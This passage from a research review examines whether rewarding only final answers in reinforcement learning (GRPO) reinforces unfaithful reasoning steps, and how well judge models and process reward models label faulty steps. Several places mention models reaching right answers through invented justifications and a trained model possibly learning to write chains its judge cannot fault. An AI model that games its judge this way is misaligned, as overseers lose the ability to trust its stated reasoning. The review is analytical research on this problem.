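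Nie and colleagues search backwards from the answer. They remove each sentence of the article and the chain in turn, and find the chain sentence whose removal most raises the answer's perplexity. They then find the earlier sentence whose removal most raises the perplexity of that sentence, and repeat this step until they reach the article.

At each stage the search follows only the strongest link, but a conclusion may need two premises. In the magazine example, the conclusion depends on both start dates. If removing the 1989 sentence has the larger effect, the search leaves the false "1864" off the path, and the chain may count as clean. Repetition causes a similar problem, since removing one of two sentences that state the same fact changes little. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Thought Branches* that a model that loses a step may write it again. They therefore let the model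 rewrite the rest of the chain many times and compare the results, whereas the perplexity method keeps the remaining text fixed.

Nie and colleagues don't report how often a faithful answer followed a faulty key path, but their totals imply a minimum. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave faithful answers 67.40% of the time, but only 39.11% of its chains had a key path with no flagged sentences. Even if all of those chains ended in faithful answers, another 28.29% of chains must have combined a faithful answer with a flagged sentence on the key path. That is 42% of the faithful answers, and the same calculation for Qwen3-1.7B also gives 42%. These minimums assume the judge's flags are correct, and a faithful answer isn't always the right one. They are still far above the 1% in physics. Weaker models, a stricter standard and a looser test of which steps matter could all contribute to the difference.

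Nie and colleagues also conclude that unfaithful content is more common in chains than in answers. But a chain counts as faithful only if every relevant sentence is faithful, and an answer is usually one short claim. When sentences are scored individually, the difference mostly disappears. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model's key paths, 81% of sentences were faithful when the answer was right and 64% when it was wrong, while 67% of its answers were faithful. For Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding figures were 93%, 81% and 92%.

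Counts from other studies vary just as widely. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 mathematics questions that an earlier model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. On these, GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. *StepGap* (2026) covers questions that require several retrieved documents. An automatic checker found missing evidence behind 12 of 13 right answers and 56 of 69 wrong ones, but 13 right answers are too few for a useful comparison.

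### Do the false steps cause trouble later?

A false step in a chain that reaches the right answer might still reflect a misreading that would lead to a wrong answer on another question. To test this, Nie and colleagues took chains with a right answer and at least one unfaithful sentence, marked the unfaithful sentences, and asked GPT-5.2 to write five new questions about the same article based on the mistake. The small model answered each new question five times, and the one it got wrong most often went into the final test.

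On those questions, 59.48% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers and 48.75% of Qwen3-1.7B's were unfaithful to the article. (Another table in the paper implies 47.75% for Qwen3-1.7B.) Nie and colleagues take this as evidence that false steps are harmful even when the first answer is right.

The test can't support that conclusion on its own, because Nie and colleagues report no control set of questions built on sound steps with the same instructions and selection. GPT-5.2's instructions called for "highly adversarial" questions with an added distractor, a tempting wrong answer and a correct answer that takes at least two steps to pin down. Small models might fail such questions whatever sentence they were built on.

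Keeping the hardest of five questions also inflates the error rate. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the original NewsQA questions were unfaithful 32.6% of the time. If the new questions were no harder and errors were independent, the worst of five candidates, each answered five times, would have an average error rate of about 57% in those same answers, close to the reported 59.48%. For Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 8%, selection alone would produce a rate of only about 23%, so its new questions must have been harder. This calculation applies only if the reported rates come from the answers used for selection, which the paper leaves unclear. If they come from fresh answers, selection would raise them only to the extent that some questions really were harder than others.

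### Are right answers a sign of better steps?

A right answer is only a weak sign of faithful reasoning. In the NewsQA chains, unfaithful sentences were about half as common when the answer was right as when it was wrong. Even in chains with right answers, they made up about one sentence in five for the weaker model and one in twelve for Qwen3-1.7B.

Part of the difference may reflect how hard each article is. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Thinking to Recall*. They sampled 100 chains for each question from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had to answer from memory, and checked the facts in each chain with a web search. On one set of questions, 41.4% of chains with only true facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On another set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

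They then compared the two kinds of chain within each question, using only questions with at least ten of each. When they plotted the accuracy of chains with false facts against the accuracy of clean chains, the lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. Chains with false facts therefore still seem less accurate, but the gap looks considerably smaller than in the pooled figures. Its size is uncertain, because noise in accuracies based on as few as ten chains can lower the slope by itself.

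The smaller, within-question difference is the one that matters for GRPO. It gives some support to the assumption in Wen and colleagues' theorem that sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. It also suggests that answer-only training may discourage false steps less than a comparison across questions would imply.

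## How well can a judge find the bad step?

A training method has to label individual steps before it can reward or penalize them. People labelled the GRACE test set, but they can't label the thousands of new rollouts a training run produces, so the judge is another model.

The simplest judge is a general language model with a prompt. Nie and colleagues used one, Qwen3-32B, to label the NewsQA chains, with "yes", "no" and "neutral" as the possible answers. A second kind of judge, the entailment classifier, only scores how well one text supports another. Li and Ng use one called HHEM-2.1 during training, as do Nie and colleagues. A third kind, the trained process reward model, learns from labelled steps. The terms overlap, and Nie and colleagues call HHEM-2.1 a process reward model because they use it to score steps.

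### Accuracy on questions with documents

Pham and colleagues tested prompted and fine-tuned judges against the human labels in GRACE. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged steps that are really bad) and recall (the share of bad steps that the judge flags).

| Judge | Wikipedia questions | Logic problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.46 |
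| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.53 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 | 49.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 65.1 | 71.21 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B matched Gemma-4-31B, a model about four times its size, on the Wikipedia questions, but it remained well behind on the logic problems. Checking whether a passage contains a claim seems easier for a small model to learn than checking whether a conclusion follows.

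Pham and colleagues don't state which label counts as positive in their F1 scores. If it is "unfaithful", a judge that flagged every step would average about 55, which is higher than Qwen3-8B scored before fine-tuning.

These scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary chains, because the test set consists of chains on which three earlier judges disagreed. The selection also makes it unfair to compare Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 74.59, with Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4, which were not used to select the chains. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three judges, and at least one of them had to be wrong whenever they disagreed about a label.

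All the judges in the table had a list of error categories in their prompt. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Such a list may help most with omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested a judge on chains with known errors. When definitions of three error types replaced a general question about factual or logical errors, the judge detected 48 percentage points more omissions, with no extra false alarms on clean chains. It caught more than 75% of contradictions and invented facts under every prompt. A judge may not look for a missing premise unless the prompt mentions it, because there is no faulty text to point at.

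### The whole chain or one step at a time

Pham and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same judge. In one, it reads the whole chain and labels every step in a single pass. In the other, it reads the chain up to a given step and labels only that step.

| Judge | One pass | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 70.7 |
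| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 65.8 | 62.7 |

Neither method is always better. An evaluation is coarse only when the judge returns one verdict for the whole chain, which loses the information about individual steps. A judge can read ten steps together and still label each one.

Seeing later steps can help a judge assess earlier ones. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a judge of mathematical solutions put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't see the later steps, and in 15.7% when it could. Much of the improvement was on exploratory detours, which look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

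The GRACE chains are short, though, with a median of four or five steps. *Graph of Verification* (2025) argues that judging a whole chain in one pass breaks down when the chain is long and complex, and proposes checking it in blocks. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on solutions to school arithmetic problems. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, checking in blocks raised the share of first errors located from 46% to 68%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, it made almost no difference.

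Working in blocks doesn't solve the problem of length either. On an artificial task with repeated additions, the block method with Llama-3.3-70B scored 99.4% at the smallest problem size and 46.6% at the largest. The chains that reasoning models write during training are often much longer than those in GRACE, so GRACE scores may overstate how well a judge would do on them.

### What the error rates mean for a chain of twenty steps

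Nie and colleagues checked HHEM-2.1 against human labels before relying on it. Master's students in AI labeled each sentence in 200 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to HotpotQA questions. Against their labels, HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86.14% and a recall of 83.25%.

Suppose a chain has 20 steps, four of them unfaithful, which is close to the rate Nie and colleagues found in this model's correct answers on NewsQA. The result depends on which label the two percentages describe, and the paper doesn't specify this.

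| Result for a 20-step chain | If they describe unfaithful steps | If they describe faithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful steps missed, out of 4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Faithful steps flagged, out of 16 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Chance that all 20 labels are right | 28% | 0.2% |

The first two rows are averages, and the last assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. The left-hand column reflects the more natural reading of the figures, since the students were looking for unfaithful sentences. But the paper gives an F1 of 83.59, and its stated precision and recall would give 84.67. The figures may therefore be averages over both labels, in which case neither column is exactly right.

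Even on the more favorable reading, a chain of 20 fully supported steps has about a 49% chance of receiving at least one flag, which would fail it under an all-or-nothing reward. With the averaged reward that Pham and colleagues use, one wrong flag would lower the score by only 0.05. Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to real errors, but it also reduces the effect of the judge's errors, which is an advantage with a judge of this quality.

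The independence assumption is probably wrong, because mistakes tend to cluster. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system that wrongly marked one central claim in a mathematical argument as false and flagged 18 steps in a row as a result. About 44% of its false alarms resulted from an earlier step in this way. Clustering doesn't change the average number of mistakes but concentrates them in fewer chains, so more chains would have all their labels right than the table implies, and some would have many wrong.

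Nie and colleagues preferred HHEM-2.1 to Qwen3-8B because the models they trained with HHEM-2.1's labels gave more faithful answers and, on average, more accurate ones. This comparison tests the whole training method rather than the labels themselves, and Qwen3-8B is a weak baseline, given its score on GRACE before fine-tuning.

### Which steps should count as wrong?

Some of the disagreement between judges is about the labelling rules. Suppose the magazine chain, which gave 1864 instead of 1844, then said that Arthur's Magazine was 125 years older than First for Women. The subtraction from 1989 is right, but the result is wrong because the first date was wrong.

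*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) treats steps that build on a mistake as having no clear label and discards everything after the first mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any such step as wrong. In GRACE, a later step that only repeats an unsupported claim can pass.

The rule for labeling steps that build on an earlier mistake can matter more than the judge's accuracy. Suppose the third of ten steps is wrong and all the later ones build on it. The share of good steps is 90% if only the original mistake counts as bad, and 20% if the later steps count as bad too. With step-by-step rewards, the stricter rule would also penalize seven inferences that may be valid in themselves.

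Finding the original mistake is hard too, since a wrong step can look plausible until its consequences appear. Wang and colleagues check whether each step is supported by the earlier ones and supports the next, then trace any problem back to its likely source. With Qwen2.5-32B judging medical reasoning, this raised the share of first errors it located from 18% to 40%, but lowered the share of sound chains it accepted from 99% to 71%.

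Sentences that make no claim, such as "Wait, I need to think", are another problem. When Nie and colleagues measure faithfulness with Qwen3-32B, they label these sentences neutral and count them as error-free. But the reward they use in training has no neutral value. HHEM-2.1 may well reject such sentences because no article supports them, and training could then discourage the pauses in which a model checks its own work.

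The size of a step also affects what a label means. Steps in GRACE are typically a few dozen words long and can contain several claims. In the Stockholm airport example, the step that the annotators marked unfaithful also correctly reported what a document said about a football coach. A penalty on that step would apply to the correct claim as well as the unfaithful part.

Splitting the chain into smaller units would separate the two claims, but smaller units are harder to judge because they leave out context. *Graph of Verification* uses small units for well-structured tasks and larger blocks for ordinary prose. It finds that extracting the exact premises of each small step in prose is unreliable. Wang and colleagues start with blocks and split one only when their two checks disagree about it.

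### Judges of mathematical reasoning

Mathematics should be easier to judge, because whether a step is right doesn't depend on what the documents say. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested 25 models on 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. They took correct solutions from PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues had released, and had GPT-4o insert particular kinds of errors, a few of which involve redundancy or circular reasoning rather than false statements. Their main score averages the F1 scores for good and bad steps. The best models reached 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people and 50 for random guessing.

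Many of the judges accepted nearly every step, good or bad. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95.5% of the good steps but caught only 21.2% of the bad ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the good steps and catching 58.2% of the bad ones. In training, a judge as lenient as ReasonEval-7B would reward most bad steps.

Newer judges do better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Zhang, Jiao and colleagues' judge scored 74.6 on PRMBench in November 2026. However, part of its training data came from PRM800K, and PRMBench's test problems come from the same source. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. The overlap probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because a smaller version scored 72.9 after its first stage of training, which used different data, and rose only to 73.9 after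 the stage that used PRM800K.

A judge can also flag good steps as bad. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies a similar test to medical reasoning. Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, a released medical reward model, caught 83.8% of the bad steps but flagged so many good ones that its overall score was only 56.1.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the judges that are best at finding bad steps are also best at picking right answers. Seven process reward models each chose one of eight solutions to a problem, using the product of the step scores. Their ranking by right answers was almost unrelated to their ranking on PRMBench (rank correlation −0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but picked right answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5.

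This evidence is weaker than it sounds because all seven models picked the right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, so small chance differences could reorder them. The result does show that a judge can be useful for choosing answers while being nearly useless for locating errors. This fits Math-Shepherd's training, which used step labels that measure a step's value, not whether it is correct.

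None of these studies compares one overall grade with a set of step labels from the same judge on the same chains. Pandit and colleagues come closest. They had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. As a judge, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong cases) of 86.5% for single steps and 89.7% for whole solutions. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step. Weaker judges marked almost every step as correct.

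Pandit and colleagues counted a solution as wrong if the judge had flagged any step in it, rather than asking for a separate grade for the whole solution. A judge that flags step nine when the mistake is in step four therefore grades the solution correctly but misgrades two steps. The judge's error need not affect a reward for the whole chain, but it would make a step-level reward penalize a sound step and reinforce the false one.

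## What happens to the reasoning when training rewards only the answer?

Nie and colleagues found that training on answers alone made one small model's answers more faithful but its chains of thought less faithful. Wen and colleagues found that the same kind of training made a larger model reason correctly more often in mathematics.

### Small models trained on answers alone

Nie and colleagues used GRPO to train three small reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The 8,000 training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supply Wikipedia passages. Each model wrote 16 rollouts per question, and only correct answers earned a reward.

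They tested the models on five sets of questions with supplied passages: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether each answer was faithful to its passage. Accuracy is an F1 score, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also tracked the chains of thought on NewsQA. As training went on, the model's answers became more faithful, but more of its chains contained at least one unfaithful sentence. They attribute this to GRPO reinforcing unfaithful steps when the answer is right.

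This measure can't show how much worse the steps became. A chain passes only if Qwen3-32B flags none of its sentences, and 6% of this model's chains passed before training, so the rate could fall by at most six percentage points. Longer chains are also more likely to fail. If each sentence has a 21% chance of being flagged, going from twelve sentences to sixteen would cut the pass rate from 6% to 2%. Nie and colleagues give the share of unfaithful sentences for the untrained model but not for the one trained with GRPO, so longer chains alone may explain the drop. The curve also covers all chains, while their explanation is about chains with right answers.

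The results for the answers are more complete, because Nie and colleagues report them for all three models. The figures below are averages over the five test sets.

| Model | Faithful answers before | Faithful answers after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.20% | 77.29% | 44.87 | 38.71 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.32% | 80.00% | 60.21 | 63.73 |
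| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.12% | 81.80% | 69.25 | 69.90 |

Only the first model's answers became more faithful. The small drop for Qwen3-0.6B is within the normal variation between training runs. Qwen3-1.7B's answers became less faithful on all five test sets. On SQuAD, its share of faithful answers fell from 93.40% to 79.56% while accuracy rose from 73.48 to 76.90. This is clearer evidence of harm than the NewsQA curve, although it concerns the answers, not the reasoning steps.

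The first model's accuracy fell even on HotpotQA, from 49.20 to 43.83, although some of the training questions came from HotpotQA and the reward was for right answers. The model may have learned to write longer answers, which the reward accepted but which overlap less with the reference, or the training run may have gone wrong. Either way, the run behind the NewsQA curve is not a clear example of training that improves answers but worsens reasoning.

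Nie and colleagues also tested the trained models on the adversarial questions that GPT-5.2 had written from the untrained models' unfaithful steps. After training, the share of faithful answers rose from 40.52% to 52.94% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52.25% to 62.16% for Qwen3-1.7B. It should have fallen if answer-only training had entrenched the misreadings in those steps. Part of the gain may arise because the questions selected were those the untrained model got wrong most often, which favours any model that makes different mistakes.

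### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Before training any models of their own, Li and Ng tested six existing reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary model, on three hallucination benchmarks. TruthfulQA and HalluQA measure how often a model's answers are truthful, and HaluEval-QA measures how often it picks the correct one of two answers. The reasoning models hallucinated more. The table shows three of the pairs, and higher scores are better.

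| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because four of the six reasoning models, including the last two in the table, were distilled. They were trained to imitate chains of thought generated by DeepSeek-R1. The other two, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, went through reinforcement learning, but R1's developers first trained it on example chains of thought.

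The lowest scores are suspicious too. Random guessing on HaluEval-QA would score 50%, so a model that scores 11.6% either strongly prefers the false answers or often fails to give a usable one. Nie and colleagues tested the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same distilled family on HaluEval, and it scored 45.90%. The two teams may have used different test procedures, and a gap this large suggests that the procedure strongly affects the score.

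Nie and colleagues' own training run is a more direct test. After answer-only GRPO, their model's score rose to 50.90% on HaluEval and fell from 34.59% to 33.29% on TruthfulQA. This is only one small model, but its drop on TruthfulQA is much smaller than the drops in the table.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval-QA responses to find out why DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes. The most common cause was an error in the reasoning. The second most common was sound reasoning followed by an answer that didn't match it. In other cases, R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

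All 200 were questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and R1 got wrong. They show how R1 fails, but they aren't examples of the reward reinforcing a false step, because an outcome reward gives no credit for a wrong answer. Li and Ng present the link to outcome rewards as a hypothesis.

Other studies disagree about the overall effect. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe work by Yao and colleagues in which supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either alone tended to increase it. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less willing to decline a question. That could raise hallucination scores even if training reinforces no false steps, because a model that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong.

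### Li and Ng's theorems

Li and Ng offer three theorems to explain why answer-only training would cause hallucinations. The first is about noise in the update. Suppose that a rollout is right with probability $p$ and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, a right rollout contributes an update $v$ and a wrong one contributes nothing. The mean update is then $pv$, and the variance is

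$$p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

They conclude that the variance is extremely high when right answers are rare. In absolute terms the reverse is true, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and is only about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. What becomes large is the variance relative to the squared mean:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\lVert v\rVert^2}{p^2\lVert v\rVert^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$. Li and Ng describe the variance as high relative to the mean in their proof, but they omit that qualification from the theorem.

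The corrected result means that learning from rare successes is slow and noisy, but not that the noise favours false statements. GRPO adds a risk because a lone right answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. If that answer was a lucky guess, the update strongly reinforces its whole chain.

The second theorem states that a model must keep its outputs varied to find right answers, and that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. But the proof assumes that every unexplored output keeps some minimum probability, which already guarantees variety. The proof doesn't show that training keeps outputs varied, and Hu and colleagues report that basic reinforcement learning algorithms tend to make them less varied.

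According to the third theorem, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training does not push it to change. This is true and explains why an existing error persists, but it does not explain why training would add new ones. None of the three theorems distinguishes the reasoning steps from the answer, so none predicts that training will reinforce false steps in chains that reach the right answer.

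### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers implicitly favours correct reasoning. Under their theorem, described earlier, GRPO makes sound chains more common on average if sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones do. They call this assumption the Logic Prior.

They define a sound chain as one whose necessary and accurate logic leads to the right answer. That makes the assumption almost true by definition, but only for flawed chains taken as a group. A particular kind of flaw can still spread. Take an invented case with three kinds of chain:

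| Kind of chain | Share of rollouts | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | +0.41 |
| Loses track of the problem | 25% | 10% | −1.35 |
| Recalls the answer and invents a justification | 25% | 95% | +0.52 |

The theorem holds here because flawed chains as a group have an average advantage of −0.41. Yet training reinforces chains with invented justifications even more than sound chains. Once the chains that lose track have disappeared, the remaining flawed chains succeed more often than the sound ones, so the theorem's assumption no longer holds. Wen and colleagues expect training to widen the gap between sound and flawed chains, but in this case training reverses it.

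Their experiments address an earlier finding about Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually score higher when K is 1, but the same models before that training often catch up as K grows. Some researchers concluded that the training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are lucky guesses. Much of their evidence comes from the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right number at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. If $D$ of $G$ sampled attempts meet that standard, then

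$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with rewards for correct answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed well ahead at every K up to 1,024 on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct. In one AIME problem, for example, the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

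These results depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which checked each chain three times. Wen and colleagues argue that a flawed chain is very unlikely to be accepted if all three checks must pass. That holds only if the checks' errors are independent, and the same model may well miss the same error three times.

They also read some chains themselves, focusing on questions where the model occasionally got the right answer but the judge rejected all of its reasoning. This tests whether the rejections were correct, but not whether the judge missed errors in the chains it accepted. They note that the trained model may have learned to write chains in which this judge can't find a mistake.

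Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B to see when the improvement appears. Their version answered about 44% of the 2024 AIME questions correctly, compared with more than 50% for the original. CoT-Pass@K on that test rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps, and the share of right answers with sound reasoning also grew on the training questions. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that on hard questions this share rose more slowly than the share of answers that were right.

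The reasoning improved but remained flawed. After 400 steps, the model answered most of its fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question of this kind, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Answer-only training can't remove the remaining flaws, because a group of sampled answers produces no update when all of them are correct.

Wen and colleagues also measured the quality of the chains without the judge. They trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate chains from different stages of the run, then tested the copies on the AIME. Copies trained on chains from later stages were more accurate, and a copy trained on chains from the fully trained model roughly matched that model's accuracy.

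Even chains that the judge had marked as flawed became better training material as the run went on. The chains had become more useful for reaching right answers. But a chain can lead to a right answer and still contain false steps, so the test can't show that the steps became more correct.

### Flaws that training leaves in place

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed reasoning in mathematics solutions with right answers. In three models at the start of training, 20% to 40% of these solutions were flawed. They then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding only the answer. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

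Because the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed constant as accuracy rose, flawed solutions with right answers became more common overall. At 40% accuracy, 12 of every 100 rollouts would have flawed reasoning and a right answer, and 28 would have sound reasoning and a right answer. At 70% accuracy, the numbers would be 21 and 49. The model gets better at mathematics, but its right answers are no more likely than before to come from sound reasoning.

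The result also shows why comparing easy and hard questions can mislead. When Ding and colleagues trained a model, the share of flawed solutions hardly changed. Before training, they had grouped questions by how often a model answered them correctly, treating the groups as stages of learning. Flawed solutions were less common on questions the model usually got right, so one would expect them to become rarer as it learned.

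*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined right answers to questions that models fail to learn during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward may come from an automatic check of the final answer. The study used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind these answers, and the scores stayed low throughout. This suggests that the models were reaching the answers by shortcuts that don't carry over to other questions.

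### Do the two sides conflict?

Part of the disagreement may arise because flawed reasoning lowers the chance of a right answer more in some tasks than in others. The table applies Wen and colleagues' formulas to a group in which half the chains of thought are sound and sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time.

| Chance that a flawed chain is right | Lead of sound chains in average advantage |
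|---|---|
| 0% | 1.81 |
| 25%, as when guessing among four options | 1.31 |
| 50%, as when guessing between two options | 0.87 |
| 85% | 0.15 |

Rewarding only the answer favours sound reasoning only to the extent that flawed reasoning leads to wrong answers. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) studied probability problems, where a miscopied number usually changes the result. In its 7-billion-parameter models, answer-based reinforcement learning reduced copying, arithmetic and derivation errors more than supervised training on example chains of thought did.

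The false "1864" in the magazine example is also a copying error, but it leaves the answer unchanged. The same may be true of many of the unfaithful sentences that Nie and colleagues counted. Rewarding only the answer is also a weak check on reasoning in multiple-choice questions. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that its medical model, trained with GRPO entirely on such questions, could reach the right letter through illogical or false reasoning.

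The two sides also use different standards, since Wen and colleagues check whether the mathematics is correct, while Nie and colleagues check whether the passage supports each sentence. If a model starts answering from memory instead of from the passage, its chains can become more accurate but less faithful. Training questions based on Wikipedia may encourage this, since models have usually seen much of Wikipedia already. Qwen3-1.7B's results on SQuAD fit this explanation, but Nie and colleagues didn't check whether the unsupported statements were true.

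Model size is a less convincing explanation. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic and found that its reasoning steps became more coherent. The study cautions that coherent steps can still add up to an invalid solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares different rewards in the same setup.

The models' earlier training may matter more. Wen and colleagues' main evidence comes from a base model with no previous training in long reasoning, whereas Nie and colleagues started with models that already reasoned at length. Wen and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning did not clearly improve a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's CoT-Pass@K in mathematics at large K. They suspect that the model had already gained from distillation most of what it could gain from answer rewards.

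How much a model learns may also affect its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that chains of thought tended to become more verifiable where accuracy rose a lot and less so where it rose little. None of Nie and colleagues' three models gained more than four points of accuracy on average.

Even with these differences, the NewsQA result fits poorly with Wen and colleagues' theory. In the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, unfaithful sentences were about half as common in chains with right answers as in chains with wrong ones. If the same pattern holds among rollouts for a single question, answer-only training should make chains more faithful, not less.

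The pattern may not hold within questions, or the longer chains that often result from training may have lowered the pass rate. It's also possible that faithfulness improved on the training questions but not on NewsQA, which wasn't in the training data. The theorem covers only the training questions, and Nie and colleagues don't report how faithful the chains were on those.

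## What happens when training gives the whole chain one pooled score?

Nie and colleagues name FSPO as an example of a method that gives the chain of thought one coarse score, but only part of FSPO fits that description. FSPO averages its sentence scores into the rollout's reward, as a purely pooled method would, but it also reverses the advantage of some sentences. If $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $s_j$ is the score of sentence $j$, the tokens in that sentence end up with

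$$A_{i,j} = \begin{cases} |A_i|\, s_j & \text{if } s_j = +1 \text{ or } -1 \\ A_i & \text{if } s_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

So FSPO always pushes the probability of entailed sentences up and that of contradicted sentences down, whether or not the answer is right. The pooled reward affects only how strong that push is. For neutral sentences, the pooled reward also determines the direction, so FSPO is as coarse as ordinary GRPO for them.

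The table applies the rule to the four invented rollouts from earlier.

| Rollout | Pooled advantage | Entailed sentences | Neutral sentences | Contradicted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, one contradiction | +1.12 | +1.12 | none | −1.12 |
| B: right, six neutral | +0.52 | +0.52 | +0.52 | none |
| C: wrong, all entailed | −0.07 | +0.07 | none | none |
| D: wrong, five contradictions | −1.57 | +1.57 | none | −1.57 |

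The false step in A, which a purely pooled reward would reinforce, now gets a penalty. The supported sentences in D, the worst rollout, get the strongest reinforcement in the group, because its strength depends on how far the rollout's score is from the group average, not on how good the sentence is.

The exception for neutral sentences could matter a lot. Pham and colleagues sorted the errors a language model found in chains for the Wikipedia questions. Of these, 39.5% were claims that no document supported, only 5.4% were direct contradictions, and 47.2% attached a fact to the wrong person or thing, which a judge may or may not count as a contradiction. If the judge scores unsupported claims as neutral, FSPO reinforces about two in five of these errors whenever the rollout does well.

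### What pooling adds in FSPO

Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, the published version of *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared FSPO with two simpler rewards. The first rewarded only the answer. The second added the average sentence score, making it a purely pooled reward. Full FSPO also reversed advantages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and about 8,500 mathematics problems, and scored sentences only for the Wikipedia questions.

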